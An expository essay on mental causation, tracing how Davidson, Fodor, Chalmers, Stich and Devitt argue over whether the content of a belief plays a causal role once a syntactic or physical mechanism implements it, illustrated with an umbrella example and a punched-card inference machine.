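# How mechanisms that implement beliefs and desires give them a causal role, and what this costs intentional explanation

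## Beliefs, contents and the question of what causes behaviour

Mental causation is the influence that mental states have on one another and on what a body does. People take it for granted in everyday life, and so do scientists. Economists, for example, explain movements in financial markets by what traders believe about next month's oil price. But it is hard to explain how such influence is possible. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could set a body moving when it had no surface to push with. Few philosophers now believe in souls of that kind, and most take the mind to be something physical. The puzzle remains, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) recounts, it now concerns mental properties. A brain can clearly move an arm, but it is less clear how it could do so because of what its owner thinks.

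A woman about to leave her flat hears drumming on the window, takes an umbrella and goes out. Anyone would explain this by saying that she believed it was raining and wanted to stay dry. Her belief and her desire are intentional states, meaning that they are about something. "Intentional" here doesn't mean "on purpose", and intentions are only one kind of intentional state. A state's content is what it is about, stated in full. The content of her belief is that it is raining, and the content of her desire is that she stay dry. Different attitudes can have the same content, since a gardener may hope that it is raining while a cricketer fears it. A content can also be false. If the drumming came from a neighbour's hose, the woman would still have taken the umbrella, so an explanation of what she did has to cite what she believed about the weather, whatever the weather was.

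If someone believes that it is raining, something in her must carry that content, presumably a state of her brain. Philosophers call this carrier a vehicle. The ink of a written sentence has a length and a chemical composition, while the sentence's meaning has neither but can be true or false. Similarly, a neural state has a location and electrical properties, and the belief that it is raining is true or false.

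An intentional explanation cites the contents of someone's beliefs, desires or intentions to show that an action made sense from the agent's point of view. This nearly always takes more than one state. A woman who believed that it was raining but wanted to get wet would have left her umbrella in the stand. Even if she wanted to stay dry, she would take it only if she also believed that it opens and did not mind carrying it. In *Mental Events* (1970), which set the terms for much of the later debate, Davidson remarked that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only as further beliefs, desires and attitudes modify them, "without limit".

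### Why a reason has to be a cause

Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that making sense of an action cannot be completely separated from saying what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* sets out the argument with a man who wants to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend. Moving his hand would serve all three aims, but he may have moved it for only one of them. In the umbrella case, suppose that the umbrella belongs to a colleague, and that the woman also wants to return it at lunch. Both desires make it reasonable to take the umbrella, but she may have taken it only because of the rain. On Davidson's account, this is true because her wish to stay dry caused her to take it and her wish to return it did not.

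Not everyone accepts that reasons are causes. *Anomalous Monism* lists several attempts to answer Davidson without that assumption, and *Dretske and the causality of reasons* argues against it with the example of a man who is setting off to visit a friend when his wife asks him to post a letter. He can truthfully tell a judge that he posted it because he was on his way to the friend. This helps to explain why he posted it, but on the article's analysis he was moved by his wife's request and his wish to do her a favour. The example shows that people offer reasons of more than one sort, but it does not help answer Davidson's challenge, which concerns someone who has two equally good reasons and acts on only one of them. Most philosophers who worry about mental causation still assume that reasons are causes.

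### The singer and the glass

Even if the woman's belief caused her to take the umbrella, it does not follow that the belief's content played any part. A cause has many properties, and usually only some of them matter to a given effect. When a square paperweight falls into soft clay, the shape of the dent depends on the paperweight's shape and the depth depends on its mass, but its colour and price make no difference.

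The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave an example in which the meaning of a sound makes no difference to its effect. A soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. In the version in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?* (Block 2003), the singer shrieks the words "Peace and quiet". The glass breaks because of the intensity and frequency of the sound, together with its own thickness and tensile strength. The meaning of the words contributes nothing, and neither does the name of the glass's owner. The glass would also have broken if she had sung nonsense syllables at the same pitch and volume, but not if she had whispered the same words.

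The shriek in this case undoubtedly has a meaning and causes destruction, but its meaning plays no part in causing the destruction. Dretske worried that beliefs might be similar. They might be vehicles that have contents and move the body, without their contents helping to cause the movement.

The singer's words may have other effects. A neighbour who understands English may hear them and turn down the radio, and we would naturally say he did so because of what they meant. But the sound reached him as vibrations in the air, and its meaning could affect his hand only through what happened in his brain when he understood it. The question about the shriek then becomes a question about the neighbour, with the same form as the question about the woman with the umbrella.

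A property has causal efficacy if it produces the effect, as the loudness of the shriek does. Causal relevance is broader, because a property has it whenever it belongs in a correct causal explanation of the effect, whether or not it helps produce that effect. Usage varies, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* reserves "efficacy" for events and "relevance" for their properties. The fear that mental properties have neither is called epiphenomenalism. In its older form, this was the doctrine that mental events are by-products of physical ones and cause nothing. The newer form accepts that mental events cause things, but denies that they ever do so because they are mental.

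### What Davidson's identity leaves open

Davidson's theory shows how one can hold that beliefs cause actions without resolving the newer worry. He began from three principles that look inconsistent. The first is that mental events cause physical events and vice versa. The second is that every cause and its effect are covered by a strict law, meaning a law without exceptions. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. In support of the third, he pointed out that anyone who attributes beliefs to a person has to treat that person as broadly rational, and physics has no counterpart to this standard. A rule such as "people who believe it is raining and want to stay dry take umbrellas" will therefore always have exceptions, and refining it brings in more beliefs and desires.

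If all this is right, then when the belief that it is raining causes a hand to close on a handle, some strict law must cover the case, and it cannot be a law about beliefs. Davidson concluded that the mental event must also have a physical description, under which the strict law applies. The woman's coming to believe, at five past eight, that it was raining is the same event as something that happened in her brain. This is token identity, the view that each particular mental event is some particular physical event. Davidson's argument rules out type identity, on which each kind of mental state would be one kind of physical state, because an identity between kinds would supply just the sort of law that he denied.

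Token identity allows beliefs to be causes. If an event in a person's brain moved her hand, and that event was her coming to believe something, then her coming to believe it moved her hand. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Alice sneezes and Bob catches her cold. Her sneeze was one event with two properties: it was a loud noise and an emission of virus. The loud noise therefore caused Bob's cold, but its loudness had nothing to do with his catching it. Likewise, identifying a belief with a physical event does not settle whether the belief's content is relevant to what it causes.

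Many critics went further and held that Davidson's view leaves content no causal role. If causes need strict laws, and only physical properties figure in strict laws, then an event seems to have its effects because of its physical properties alone. As Adams puts it in *Comparison Shopping in the Philosophy of Mind*, Davidson preserves the causal efficacy of mental states, but independently of their mental properties. Adams also reports a related argument by Ted Honderich. On Davidson's account of action, a person makes a movement intentionally only if an intention causes it. But if the event that is the intention causes the movement, and its being an intention plays no part, then the link between what the person intended and what the body did looks accidental, which is not enough for Davidson's account.

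In 1993 Davidson replied that the complaint rests on a mistake. He held that events cause other events, but not "in virtue of" any particular property, and that properties enter only when someone describes the events to explain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the critics' question, as Davidson saw it, to asking whether an event had its effect because of its English description or its German one. Few of the critics were satisfied. The paperweight did seem to make a square dent because it was square, and this has nothing to do with how anybody describes it.

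Even on Davidson's terms, the question remains, but it is now about explanation. Suppose a bomb brings down a bridge, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day. "The most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse" is then true but explains nothing, whereas "a bomb went off under it" does explain the collapse. The critics wanted to know whether "she believed that it was raining" explains her movement, as the second description explains the collapse, or only picks out its cause, as the first does.

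### Roles and what fills them

Davidson gave no general account of what makes a brain event a belief. The most influential account is functionalism, on which a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The belief that it is raining typically arises from seeing drops on the pavement, hearing drumming on the window or listening to the forecast on the radio. It also interacts with other mental states. Together with the belief that rain makes steps slippery, it leads to the belief that the steps are slippery. Together with a desire, it leads to behaviour. Someone who wants to stay dry reaches for an umbrella, and a gardener who wants to save water leaves the tap off.

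When the woman believes that it is raining, she has the role property, which is the property of being in some state or other that plays this role. A particular state of her brain plays the role, and the physical property that enables it to do so is the realiser. Block describes the two as properties of different orders. A second-order property is the property of having some other, usually first-order, properties with certain causal relations, and a functional property is a second-order property whose causal relations are tied to inputs and outputs.

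The separation of role from realiser matters because different realisers can play the same role. Functionalists usually argue this for pain, whose neural basis probably differs a little from one person to the next, differs more between people and cats, and may differ dramatically in an octopus. The same reasoning applies to beliefs about the weather. The woman's husband, who also takes an umbrella, can share her belief without sharing her exact neural state, and her own brain may realise that belief differently in ten years' time. A visitor from another planet with no neurons could also hold it, provided that something inside the visitor played the same role. This multiple realisation is the standard reason for denying that the role property is identical with any one of its realisers.

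Multiple realisation lets the physical facts vary while the mental facts stay the same. Supervenience forbids the reverse. Davidson explained it as the claim that two events cannot be alike in all physical respects and differ in some mental respect, and that an object cannot alter mentally without altering physically. If the woman looks out, sees the hose and stops believing that it is raining, then something physical has changed as well. If a few of her neurons die and others take over their work, she may go on believing exactly what she believed before. Supervenience is a weaker commitment than functionalism, and materialists who disagree about nearly everything else tend to accept it. It says that mental differences require physical ones, but not why they do. (Where contents depend partly on a thinker's surroundings, the physical facts in question have to take in more than the brain.)

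A belief's role and its content are not obviously the same thing. The role of the umbrella belief is a pattern of causes and effects, whereas its content is a condition that the weather may or may not meet. Jerry Fodor, who did much to connect functionalism with psychology, wrote in a passage Adams quotes that functionalism is "neutral, hence uninformative" about how states with content can act as causes. Adams thinks role properties face the same difficulty as contents, because in any actual creature the physical make-up of the state appears to turn inputs into outputs. If he is right, identifying the belief with its role does not yet make its being a belief causally relevant, let alone its being a belief about rain.

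### The problem

Beliefs seem to need a mechanism to cause anything. A hand closes on a handle because muscles contract, muscles contract because nerves fire, and a belief with no physical or computational basis could not make a nerve fire. Functionalists and defenders of computational theories of mind hold that a belief can move a person's hand because something in that person implements it. In computational theories, the mechanism operates on symbols and responds only to their syntax, which is the set of properties they have independently of what they mean.

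Suppose that neuroscientists describe that something completely. They trace the vibration of the window pane to her ear, through her auditory system and the regions that determine what she does next, and out along the nerves of her arm. They can account for every movement of her fingers in terms of firing rates and connections, without mentioning rain. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) considers how he raised his arm to turn on his computer, and asks "what work is there left to do" for his reasons if there is a neurophysiological explanation of the arm's motion. Some philosophers have turned this worry into an argument that a sufficient physical cause excludes any other, but the worry does not depend on the argument's details. In a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, Dretske said the prevailing wisdom among materialists was that the facts behind a state's meaning "will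 (indeed must)" prove irrelevant to explaining what the state does.

Dretske (1989) wrote that if beliefs and desires made no causal difference to behaviour, he failed to see why they would be worth having. Writing for a general audience fifteen years later, he observed that we explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, but that materialists have a hard time explaining how such states could affect behaviour (Dretske 2004). The mechanism that was supposed to let the woman's belief move her hand appears able to move it by itself. Perhaps "it is raining" matters to the movement of her hand in a way that "peace and quiet" never mattered to the glass, but a description of the mechanism does not, on its face, show how.

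## How a mechanism can implement a belief

Defenders of the computational theory of mind hold that the umbrella-carrying woman's belief that it is raining consists in a certain relation between her and a symbol in her head that means that it is raining. Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, which John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, pointed out that this gives psychologists two things to vary. She would believe something else if the symbol were different, and she would hope or fear that it was raining if she stood in a different relation to the same symbol.

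Philosophers often picture these relations as boxes, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. The symbol for "it is raining" is in her belief box, the symbol for "I stay dry" is in her desire box, and her brain uses the contents of each box differently. Like sentences, the symbols have parts and a grammar, so the symbol for "if it is raining, the steps are slippery" contains the symbol for "it is raining". Fodor called this system the language of thought. Nobody can find its sentences by introspecting, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, they must act as causes if the theory is to explain rational behaviour.

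### The formality condition

Fodor added a restriction, which he called the formality condition. It holds that mental processes are computations, and that a computation depends on the form of symbols, not their meaning. An operation is formal if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or any other semantic property. Fodor admitted that he could not strictly define "formal" because he had no complete list of semantic properties. He instead used a metaphor in which formal operations apply to symbols because of the symbols' shapes.

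His main illustration was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. It took orders to arrange blocks, reported where they were and discussed its plans in something close to English, but the blocks did not exist. The programmer had set the machine's memory to what it would have contained if they had. If the program had beliefs, they were all false, but this did not affect what it did. The woman's case is similar when the drumming comes from a neighbour's hose. Her ears deliver the same symbol as they would in a downpour, and everything after that happens in the same way.

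Under this condition, a difference in content between two beliefs can affect what someone does only if the symbols also differ in form. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. On Fodor's account, he could court her when he thought of her as Jocasta and recoil when he thought of her as his mother, because "Jocasta" and "my mother" correspond to differently shaped symbols in his head, which can have different effects.

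### A machine that draws a conclusion

A process can respect meaning reliably without ever responding to it. For example, a machine can follow modus ponens, the rule that allows one to infer "Q" from "if P, then Q" and "P", by matching the shapes of the symbols.

A simple example is a machine that works on punched cards. Each card has a left field and a right field, each with four positions that can be punched. Holes at positions 1 and 3 mean "it is raining", and holes at positions 2 and 3 mean "the steps are slippery". A card with a notch in its top edge means that if the sentence on the left is true, so is the sentence on the right. A card without a notch has only its left field punched, and means whatever that pattern means.

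A notched card drops into a holder and stays there. When a plain card stops in the slot beside it, spring-loaded feelers press on the left fields of both cards, with one feeler for each of the four positions on each card. A feeler drops if it meets a hole. The switch at each position closes if both feelers drop or if neither does. The four switches are wired in series, so current flows only if the two patterns match at all four positions. The current drives a punch, which copies the right field of the notched card onto the left field of a blank card. If the holder is empty, the circuit stays open.

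Someone now feeds in a notched card with holes at 1 and 3 on the left and at 2 and 3 on the right, followed by a plain card with holes at 1 and 3. Both feelers drop at positions 1 and 3 and neither drops at positions 2 and 4, so all four switches close. The machine then produces a plain card with holes at 2 and 3. It has gone from "if it is raining, the steps are slippery" and "it is raining" to "the steps are slippery".

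The table lists the four possible states of the world. "If" has its logical meaning here, so a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

| Raining? | Steps slippery? | Notched card | Plain card | Card produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | True |
| Yes | No | False | True | False |
| No | Yes | True | False | True |
| No | No | True | False | False |

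The first row is the only one in which both input cards are true, and the output card is also true in that row. The machine therefore never produces a false card from two true ones. Yet none of its parts detects rain, slipperiness or truth, and an engineer could explain every movement in terms of holes, springs and current.

The guarantee depends on how people read the notch. If it meant "or", the same mechanism would produce "the steps are slippery" from "it is raining or the steps are slippery" and "it is raining", which does not follow. So the builder had to give the notch an effect that suits its meaning. But the hole patterns can be given other meanings. If holes 1 and 3 meant "Tom is in Paris" and holes 2 and 3 meant "Tom is in France", the machine would reason just as well as before.

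Fodor thought this idea, which he traced to Alan Turing, was the best thing in cognitive science. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he called it the first remotely plausible mechanical theory of how a normative property could have causal powers. That property is rationality, which thinking ought to have and sometimes does. He did not claim the idea covered all human rationality. A person who learns that it is raining and sees dry steps may give up the conditional instead of drawing the conclusion, and the card machine cannot do that.

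In *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, Devitt (1991) complained that Fodor used "formal" and "syntactic" as if they meant the same thing. A pattern of holes is a physical feature of a single card, whereas being a conditional depends on how a card works together with other cards. A spoken sentence and a written one can both be conditionals without having any physical shape in common. In Devitt's terms, the holes and the notch implement the syntax. This raises the question of what it takes for a physical thing to implement anything.

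### Chalmers's definition

According to David Chalmers in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Many later discussions start from this account.

He made this exact first for finite-state automata, the simplest kind of abstract machine. An automaton of this kind has a list of internal states, a list of inputs and a list of outputs, with a rule for every combination of state and input. The rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) means that from state S, on input I, the automaton goes into state S′ and gives output O′. A physical system P implements an automaton M if some mapping f takes P's states, inputs and outputs to M's and meets the following condition for every rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) of M:

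Whenever P is in a state s with f(s) = S and gets an input i with f(i) = I, this reliably causes P to go into a state s′ with f(s′) = S′ and give an output o′ with f(o′) = O′.

The card machine, for example, is "loaded" when the conditional about rain and steps is in the holder and "empty" when nothing is. Suppose that only three cards ever arrive: that conditional, "it is raining" and "it is windy". The machine then has six rules, one for each combination of state and input.

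| | Conditional arrives | "It is raining" arrives | "It is windy" arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Becomes loaded, no output | Stays empty, no output | Stays empty, no output |
| Loaded | Stays loaded, no output | Stays loaded, produces "the steps are slippery" | Stays loaded, no output |

Many physical states count as "loaded", since the card may be creased or dusty, and f maps them all to the same formal state. The definition covers every input, including those the machine never receives. Suppose that on Tuesday someone feeds in the conditional and then "it is raining", and the machine produces its conclusion, "the steps are slippery". A faulty copy, with its switches jammed shut, punches the same card whenever any plain card follows a notched one. Given the same cards on Tuesday, it produces the same result. But it would also have produced that result if "it is windy" had followed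 the conditional, so it does not implement the table, even if nobody ever gives it that card.

The six rules leave out something that matters for thought, because they would stay the same if the machine compared no patterns and simply had a separate wire for each card. Chalmers therefore moved to combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components, [S¹, S², S³, …]. Their rules specify how each component's next value depends on the whole list and the input, and it is natural to require also that each component correspond to a separate region of the physical system. In the card machine, the components would include the hole positions in the holder. Such a description shows that the pattern for "it is raining" is part of the conditional, and that the machine's behaviour depends on the pattern being there.

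To get from implementing a computation to having beliefs, Chalmers relied on functionalism. He called a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Flying is not an organisational invariant, because an aeroplane can keep its pattern of interactions while standing on the ground. Nor is digestion, because metal parts that interacted in the same pattern would not break down food. If functionalists are right, beliefs are organisational invariants, so replacing neurons with silicon chips that did the same job would not change a person's beliefs. Chalmers made an exception for whatever part of a belief's content comes from the thinker's surroundings.

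### Whether a wall runs a word processor

John Searle and Hilary Putnam argued that the conditions for implementing a computation are too easily met for implementation to explain anything. In 1990 Searle claimed that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Putnam had argued for a similar conclusion in 1988. His argument can be illustrated with a rock and an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:10, the rock's exact physical state never repeats, because its molecules are always moving and its temperature drifts. If p1 to p10 are its states at the start of each minute, we can define A as being in p1, p3, p5, p7 or p9, and B as being in one of the others. The rock then alternates between A and B at each step, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without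 inputs. If rocks implement the same computations as brains, then either rocks think or those computations don't explain why brains think.

Chalmers replied that Putnam had considered only what the rock actually did. A system implements a rule from A to B only if it would go into state B whenever it was in state A, and this must hold for every rule, including those that never come into play. Putnam's list of states doesn't determine which state would have come next if a passer-by had kicked the rock at 12:04. The jammed card machine doesn't meet the requirement either.

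Chalmers conceded that Putnam's argument can be repaired for automata without inputs, and concluded that such automata are a poor model of a mind. A structured automaton is much harder to implement. One with a thousand components, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 possible states, and its rules assign each state one of 10^1000 possible successors. Chalmers put the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all these rules at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). This figure is less decisive than it seems, because Searle and Putnam can examine the wall before choosing a mapping, rather than choosing one at random. The requirement that the transitions be reliable does limit their choice, as does the requirement, if one accepts it, that the components be separate pieces of wall.

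Another reply is to accept that the wall runs WordStar but deny that running the right program is enough for having a mind. A wall doesn't answer questions or avoid obstacles, so it has no behaviour for a program to explain. But explaining behaviour still requires the counterfactuals. When we say that the woman took her umbrella because she thought it was raining, we partly mean that she would have left it if she had thought the sun was out. A mapping drawn up after the event gives no grounds for the second claim.

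The definition still allows everything to implement some computation, even if only a single-state automaton, and a desktop computer implements many computations at once. Chalmers thought this was harmless as long as few things implement any given complex computation. Others think that a system's causal structure does not determine which of its many computations it is really performing.

### Intentional laws and what sustains them

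Fodor also used implementation to show that content can be causally responsible for behaviour. In "Making Mind Matter More" (1989), he answered Davidson's critics by denying that a property needs a strict law to be causally relevant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he held that a property makes a difference if having it makes one event sufficient, under the laws, for another.

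The encyclopedia offers a candidate for such a law. If someone wants a thing, believes she can get it by acting in a certain way and judges this to be the best course, then, other things being equal, she will form the intention to act that way and do so. The woman wants to stay dry, believes that taking the umbrella will keep her dry and thinks it best to take it. She might faint in the hall, in which case other things are not equal. When they are equal, her having a belief and a desire with these contents is sufficient for her taking the umbrella, and Fodor thought nobody could reasonably ask for more. By this test the belief differs from the soprano's shriek, because no law, even a rough one, connects sounds that mean "peace and quiet" with broken glass. The law that does apply connects broken glass with loud sounds of the right frequency.

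Fodor also argued that the critics' standard would rule out too much. If only the properties that physicists mention can be causally responsible, then being a mountain cannot be why Everest has glaciers, since "mountain" is not a term in physics. Geology books would be wrong to explain the glaciers that way. This is a good reason to distrust the standard, but it does not supply an alternative.

A law of this sort holds because some mechanism implements it. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), in passages that Devitt quotes, Fodor observed that it is a law, "more or less", that tall parents have tall children. Biologists can describe the mechanism that implements this law in terms of genes, without mentioning being tall. Fodor thought psychology was similar, with laws that concern contents and computational mechanisms whose theory belongs "one level down". On this view, the formality condition is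 a claim about the mechanisms and does not restrict the laws.

The example of parents' and children's height shows that a law and its mechanism can have different vocabularies, but it is a poor model of causal responsibility, because parents' height does not make their children tall. If a surgeon lengthened a couple's legs, their later children would be no taller, because genes produce the height of both generations. If content were related to behaviour in the same way, it would reliably indicate what people were about to do without helping to cause it. Striking a match is a better comparison, because the striking does cause the match to light, by way of a mechanism. Struck matches light, other things being equal, and chemists explain this by friction, heat and the compounds in the match head.

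For Fodor, separating laws from mechanisms also usefully allows different mechanisms to sustain the same law. He therefore expected the states that fall under one psychological law to vary a good deal in their syntax. In *Special Sciences* (1974), he had already attacked the assumption that every science must reduce to physics, an assumption with the odd result that "the more the special sciences succeed, the more they ought to disappear". If psychologists described only mechanisms instead of laws, they would need a separate description for each kind of mechanism and would miss what all the cases had in common.

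Several objections concern the laws themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on mental causation reports a fear that "other things being equal" makes a law empty, as if it meant "people do what they judge best, except when they don't". But if we know the mechanism that implements a law, we can say in advance which conditions it needs and what would disrupt it, so we don't have to call a case an exception just because the law fails there. Another objection is that we predict what people will do by imagining ourselves in their place, without using any laws. This may be true, but it hardly shows that there are no laws.

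Fodor himself raised the most serious difficulty when he asked what the mechanism is. The laws about beliefs may hold only because physical properties underlie the mental ones and do all the causing. Mental properties would then look like "freeloaders", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Fodor's definition of causal responsibility does not exclude this, since it requires a law that mentions the property but does not specify what makes the law true.

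### What ties the symbol to rain

The card machine turns cards into other cards. Devitt noted that this covers only one of the three kinds of process that psychologists study, the kind that leads from thoughts to other thoughts. The other two lead from the senses to thoughts and from thoughts to behaviour. The sound of rain on the window has to put the right symbol in the woman's belief box, and the resulting intention has to move her hand. Devitt argued that syntax consists entirely of relations among symbols, so it cannot explain these steps, including why the sound of rain produces this symbol and the sound of traffic does not. He concluded that psychological laws have to mention some kind of meaning, though perhaps only a kind that depends on what is inside the thinker.

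An engineer could give the machine a moisture sensor on the roof that punched an "it is raining" card whenever it got wet. Every step would still be physical, but the card would now be connected to rain regardless of how anyone interpreted it. Fodor thought something like this explains the difference between people and the computers he had in mind. When a machine prints "Robin Roberts won 28" in answer to a question about baseball, the sentence is about the pitcher only because the programmer interprets it that way. When Fodor had the same thought, it was about Roberts, he supposed, because of how the two of them were situated in the world, perhaps causally.

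If content depends partly on relations to things outside the head, a symbol's syntax cannot guarantee its content, because syntax lies wholly inside the head and no internal property can guarantee that a thing stands in an external relation. Brook and Stainton (1997) describe this problem for Fodor in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*. Fodor himself made the comparison: "It's as though one's having ears should somehow guarantee that one has siblings." He therefore needed a theory to connect the laws about content with the computations that were supposed to implement them. Without one, it is hard to see why a mechanism that responds only to syntax should conform to a law about thoughts of rain.

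Chalmers deliberately left meaning out of his definition, because an account of implementation has to cover even Turing machines that have no interesting interpretation, such as those with randomly chosen rules. He also thought that content was too poorly understood to be a foundation for computation. Fodor gave meaning a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he denied that computational steps are sensitive to meaning but accepted that meaning helps determine which computational state a system is in. On his view, a state could be the state it is partly because it is about rain, even though nothing in the machinery responds to that fact.

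The machine shows how a process can handle symbols in ways that fit their meanings without detecting those meanings, and so how thinking could be both rational and mechanical. But if its owners gave every hole pattern a new meaning, it would still punch in the same places. The philosopher Stephen Stich took the formality condition to mean that psychologists could describe the syntax of people's mental states and leave out what those states are about.

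## Whether content becomes redundant once syntax does the work

Stich developed this suggestion into the syntactic theory of the mind in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*. Psychologists who adopted the theory would still explain what people do by internal states that interact much as beliefs and desires do, but they would sort those states by their syntax, without referring to their meaning.

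Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, a paper that first appeared in 1991, divides the psychologist's job into three parts. She first picks a set of abstract formulas, such as those of a logical language. She then supposes that everyone has brain states that help to cause behaviour, and that these states correspond to the formulas. The correspondence can differ between people, so a firing pattern that corresponds to the formula R in the woman with the umbrella may correspond to nothing in her husband. Finally, the psychologist states her laws in terms of the formulas. One of them might be:

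Anyone with a belief state that corresponds to "A → B" and another that corresponds to A tends to acquire one that corresponds to B.

Other laws link the formulas to the senses and to behaviour. For instance, drumming on a window tends to produce a belief state that corresponds to R, and that state combines with a certain desire state to move the woman's hand towards an umbrella. We can use these laws to predict what she will do, but none of them includes the fact that R is about rain.

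Stich wanted to keep content out of science partly because he thought people ascribe it too erratically. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a young child who says that Daddy is a doctor. She counts as believing it if we want to know whether she can tell a visitor what her father's job is, but perhaps not if we want to know whether she understands what doctors are. Marras wrote in a review of Stich's book that the argument rests on the claim that everyday psychology sorts mental states in a way that is "irremediably vague" and depends on the context and the observer.

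Stich did not conclude that there are no beliefs. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) point out in *Staving Off Catastrophe* that no science recognises comfortable chairs either, and that this is no reason to doubt that such chairs exist. But on their reading of Fodor, beliefs matter because we use them to explain behaviour, and those explanations are false if no respectable science recognises beliefs.

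### The puzzle and Fodor's reply

Fodor held that mental processes respond only to syntax, and also that the laws of psychology mention content. Stich asked how he could have it both ways. His challenge has four steps:

1. Mental processes are computations, so they respond only to the syntactic properties of symbols.
2. The laws of psychology are the laws of mental processes.
3. The laws of a process should mention only the properties to which the process responds.
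4. Therefore, the laws of psychology should mention syntax and leave content out.

The card machine shows why the conclusion that content is redundant is hard to resist. Adding what the holes mean to a manual of the machine's workings would not help anyone predict better what it will punch.

Fodor rejected the second step. He placed laws about content one level above the computations that implement them, so he thought that "everything's fine except that Stich has missed a distinction". In an unpublished paper that Devitt quotes, Fodor added that psychologists probably could not restate the laws in syntactic terms, because people may reach similar results through different computations.

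Suppose two friends each believe that they owe fourteen pounds. One mentally represents the number in decimal notation, as 14, and the other in binary, as 1110. The symbols have different lengths and different rules for addition. Yet both friends will hand over a ten-pound note and four pound coins, and for the same reason. A law about people who believe that they owe fourteen pounds covers them both, but a psychologist who stuck to syntax would need two laws and could not say what the cases had in common. Fodor concluded that the generalisations from which psychologists start are "quite likely irreducibly semantic".

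If people's heads do vary in this way, Fodor has a good answer to the charge that content is redundant, but he still has to show that there are two levels.

### Devitt's two tests

Devitt agreed with Stich that Fodor could not keep both content and the first step, but thought he should give up the first step. That step is ambiguous because Fodor did not distinguish formal properties from syntactic ones. If it concerns formal properties, such as arrays of neurons, it is about hardware. Psychologists would no more put such properties in their laws than they would put the firing of a particular nerve fibre in a law about pain. "If you go formal, you stop doing psychology," Devitt wrote. A claim about hardware leaves psychologists free to mention content, so this reading raises no puzzle. The puzzle arises because Fodor mostly meant syntax, which he placed at a psychological level of its own,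 above the neurons and below the laws about beliefs.

Devitt also warned that appeals to levels can be too easy. An astrologer whose claims have no support in astronomy could always say that horoscopes describe the planets at a different level. To rule this out, Devitt set two tests. Each theory must explain something the other does not, and the higher-level properties must plausibly depend on the lower-level ones. This dependence may be reduction, as water reduces to H2O, or implementation, as brain states implement pain.

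On the first test, Devitt asked what the syntactic theory was supposed to explain. Fodor had argued that psychologists should describe behaviour by its content, for example as taking an umbrella to stay dry, and laws about content already explain behaviour described that way. That leaves the syntactic theory to explain physical movements. It would explain how sound waves produce a symbol and how a symbol makes fingers close. Devitt objected that such laws connect psychology to physics and so do not form a level between the two. This is the weaker of his two arguments, because someone who discovers how vibrations in the ear produce the right symbol has explained something that the laws about content leave out, whether or not we call the result a level. Devitt himself thought such laws worth looking for.

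His second test raises a more serious problem. Syntax consists only of relations among symbols, and none of these relations involves the weather, so syntax alone cannot implement the property of being about rain.

Fodor's best evidence that syntax can stand in for meaning was the kind of inference the card machine makes. Devitt accepted this as an explanation of how people can be rational, but denied that it showed syntax implementing content. People tend to infer the consequent from a conditional and its antecedent, but this law involves only conditionals, antecedents and consequents, which are already syntactic. Computers can follow the law in many ways, but in each case one piece of syntax implements another.

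Psychological laws about inference don't have to match relations of meaning either. People are bad at *modus tollens*, the rule that lets us infer "it is not raining" from "if it is raining, the steps are slippery" and "the steps are not slippery". A law that people tend to miss this inference would be as good a law of psychology as any other, even though it describes a failure to reason logically.

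Devitt's own view was that laws of inference involve only syntax, while laws about the senses and behaviour also involve meaning, but only "narrow" meaning, which depends on what is inside the thinker. For example, a symbol narrowly means "echidna" rather than "platypus" because of the kind of sensory input that produces it and perhaps the kind of behaviour it leads to. If someone believes that a man is a bachelor and infers that he is unmarried, Devitt would say that she believes all bachelors are unmarried and is following a general rule for sentences of the form "all Fs are G". The rule is syntactic, and we mention bachelors only when we apply it to her inference.

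This preserves less of content than it may seem to. Devitt thought that psychologists should consider only what is inside the skin, so they could ignore the fact that rain outside makes the woman's belief true. His laws mention a state that drumming and drops on the pavement tend to produce, but they leave out that the state is true only if it is raining.

### Fat syntax

Stich answered Devitt by distinguishing two ways of deciding whether two brain states have the same syntax. "Skinny" syntax depends only on how the states interact with other states. "Fat" syntax also depends on what stimuli produce them and what behaviour they cause. Stich granted that his earlier writing had been unclear about this, but said he had always meant fat syntax.

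Devitt compared Stich to a vegetable grower who promises to use only natural fertilisers, then explains that he meant natural fertilisers or whatever artificial ones the vegetables need to survive. Devitt has the stronger argument here. If R's identity as a symbol depends partly on its being produced by drumming on windows, then its fat syntax is very close to what Devitt calls its narrow meaning, and Stich's theory is no longer a psychology without meaning in any very radical sense.

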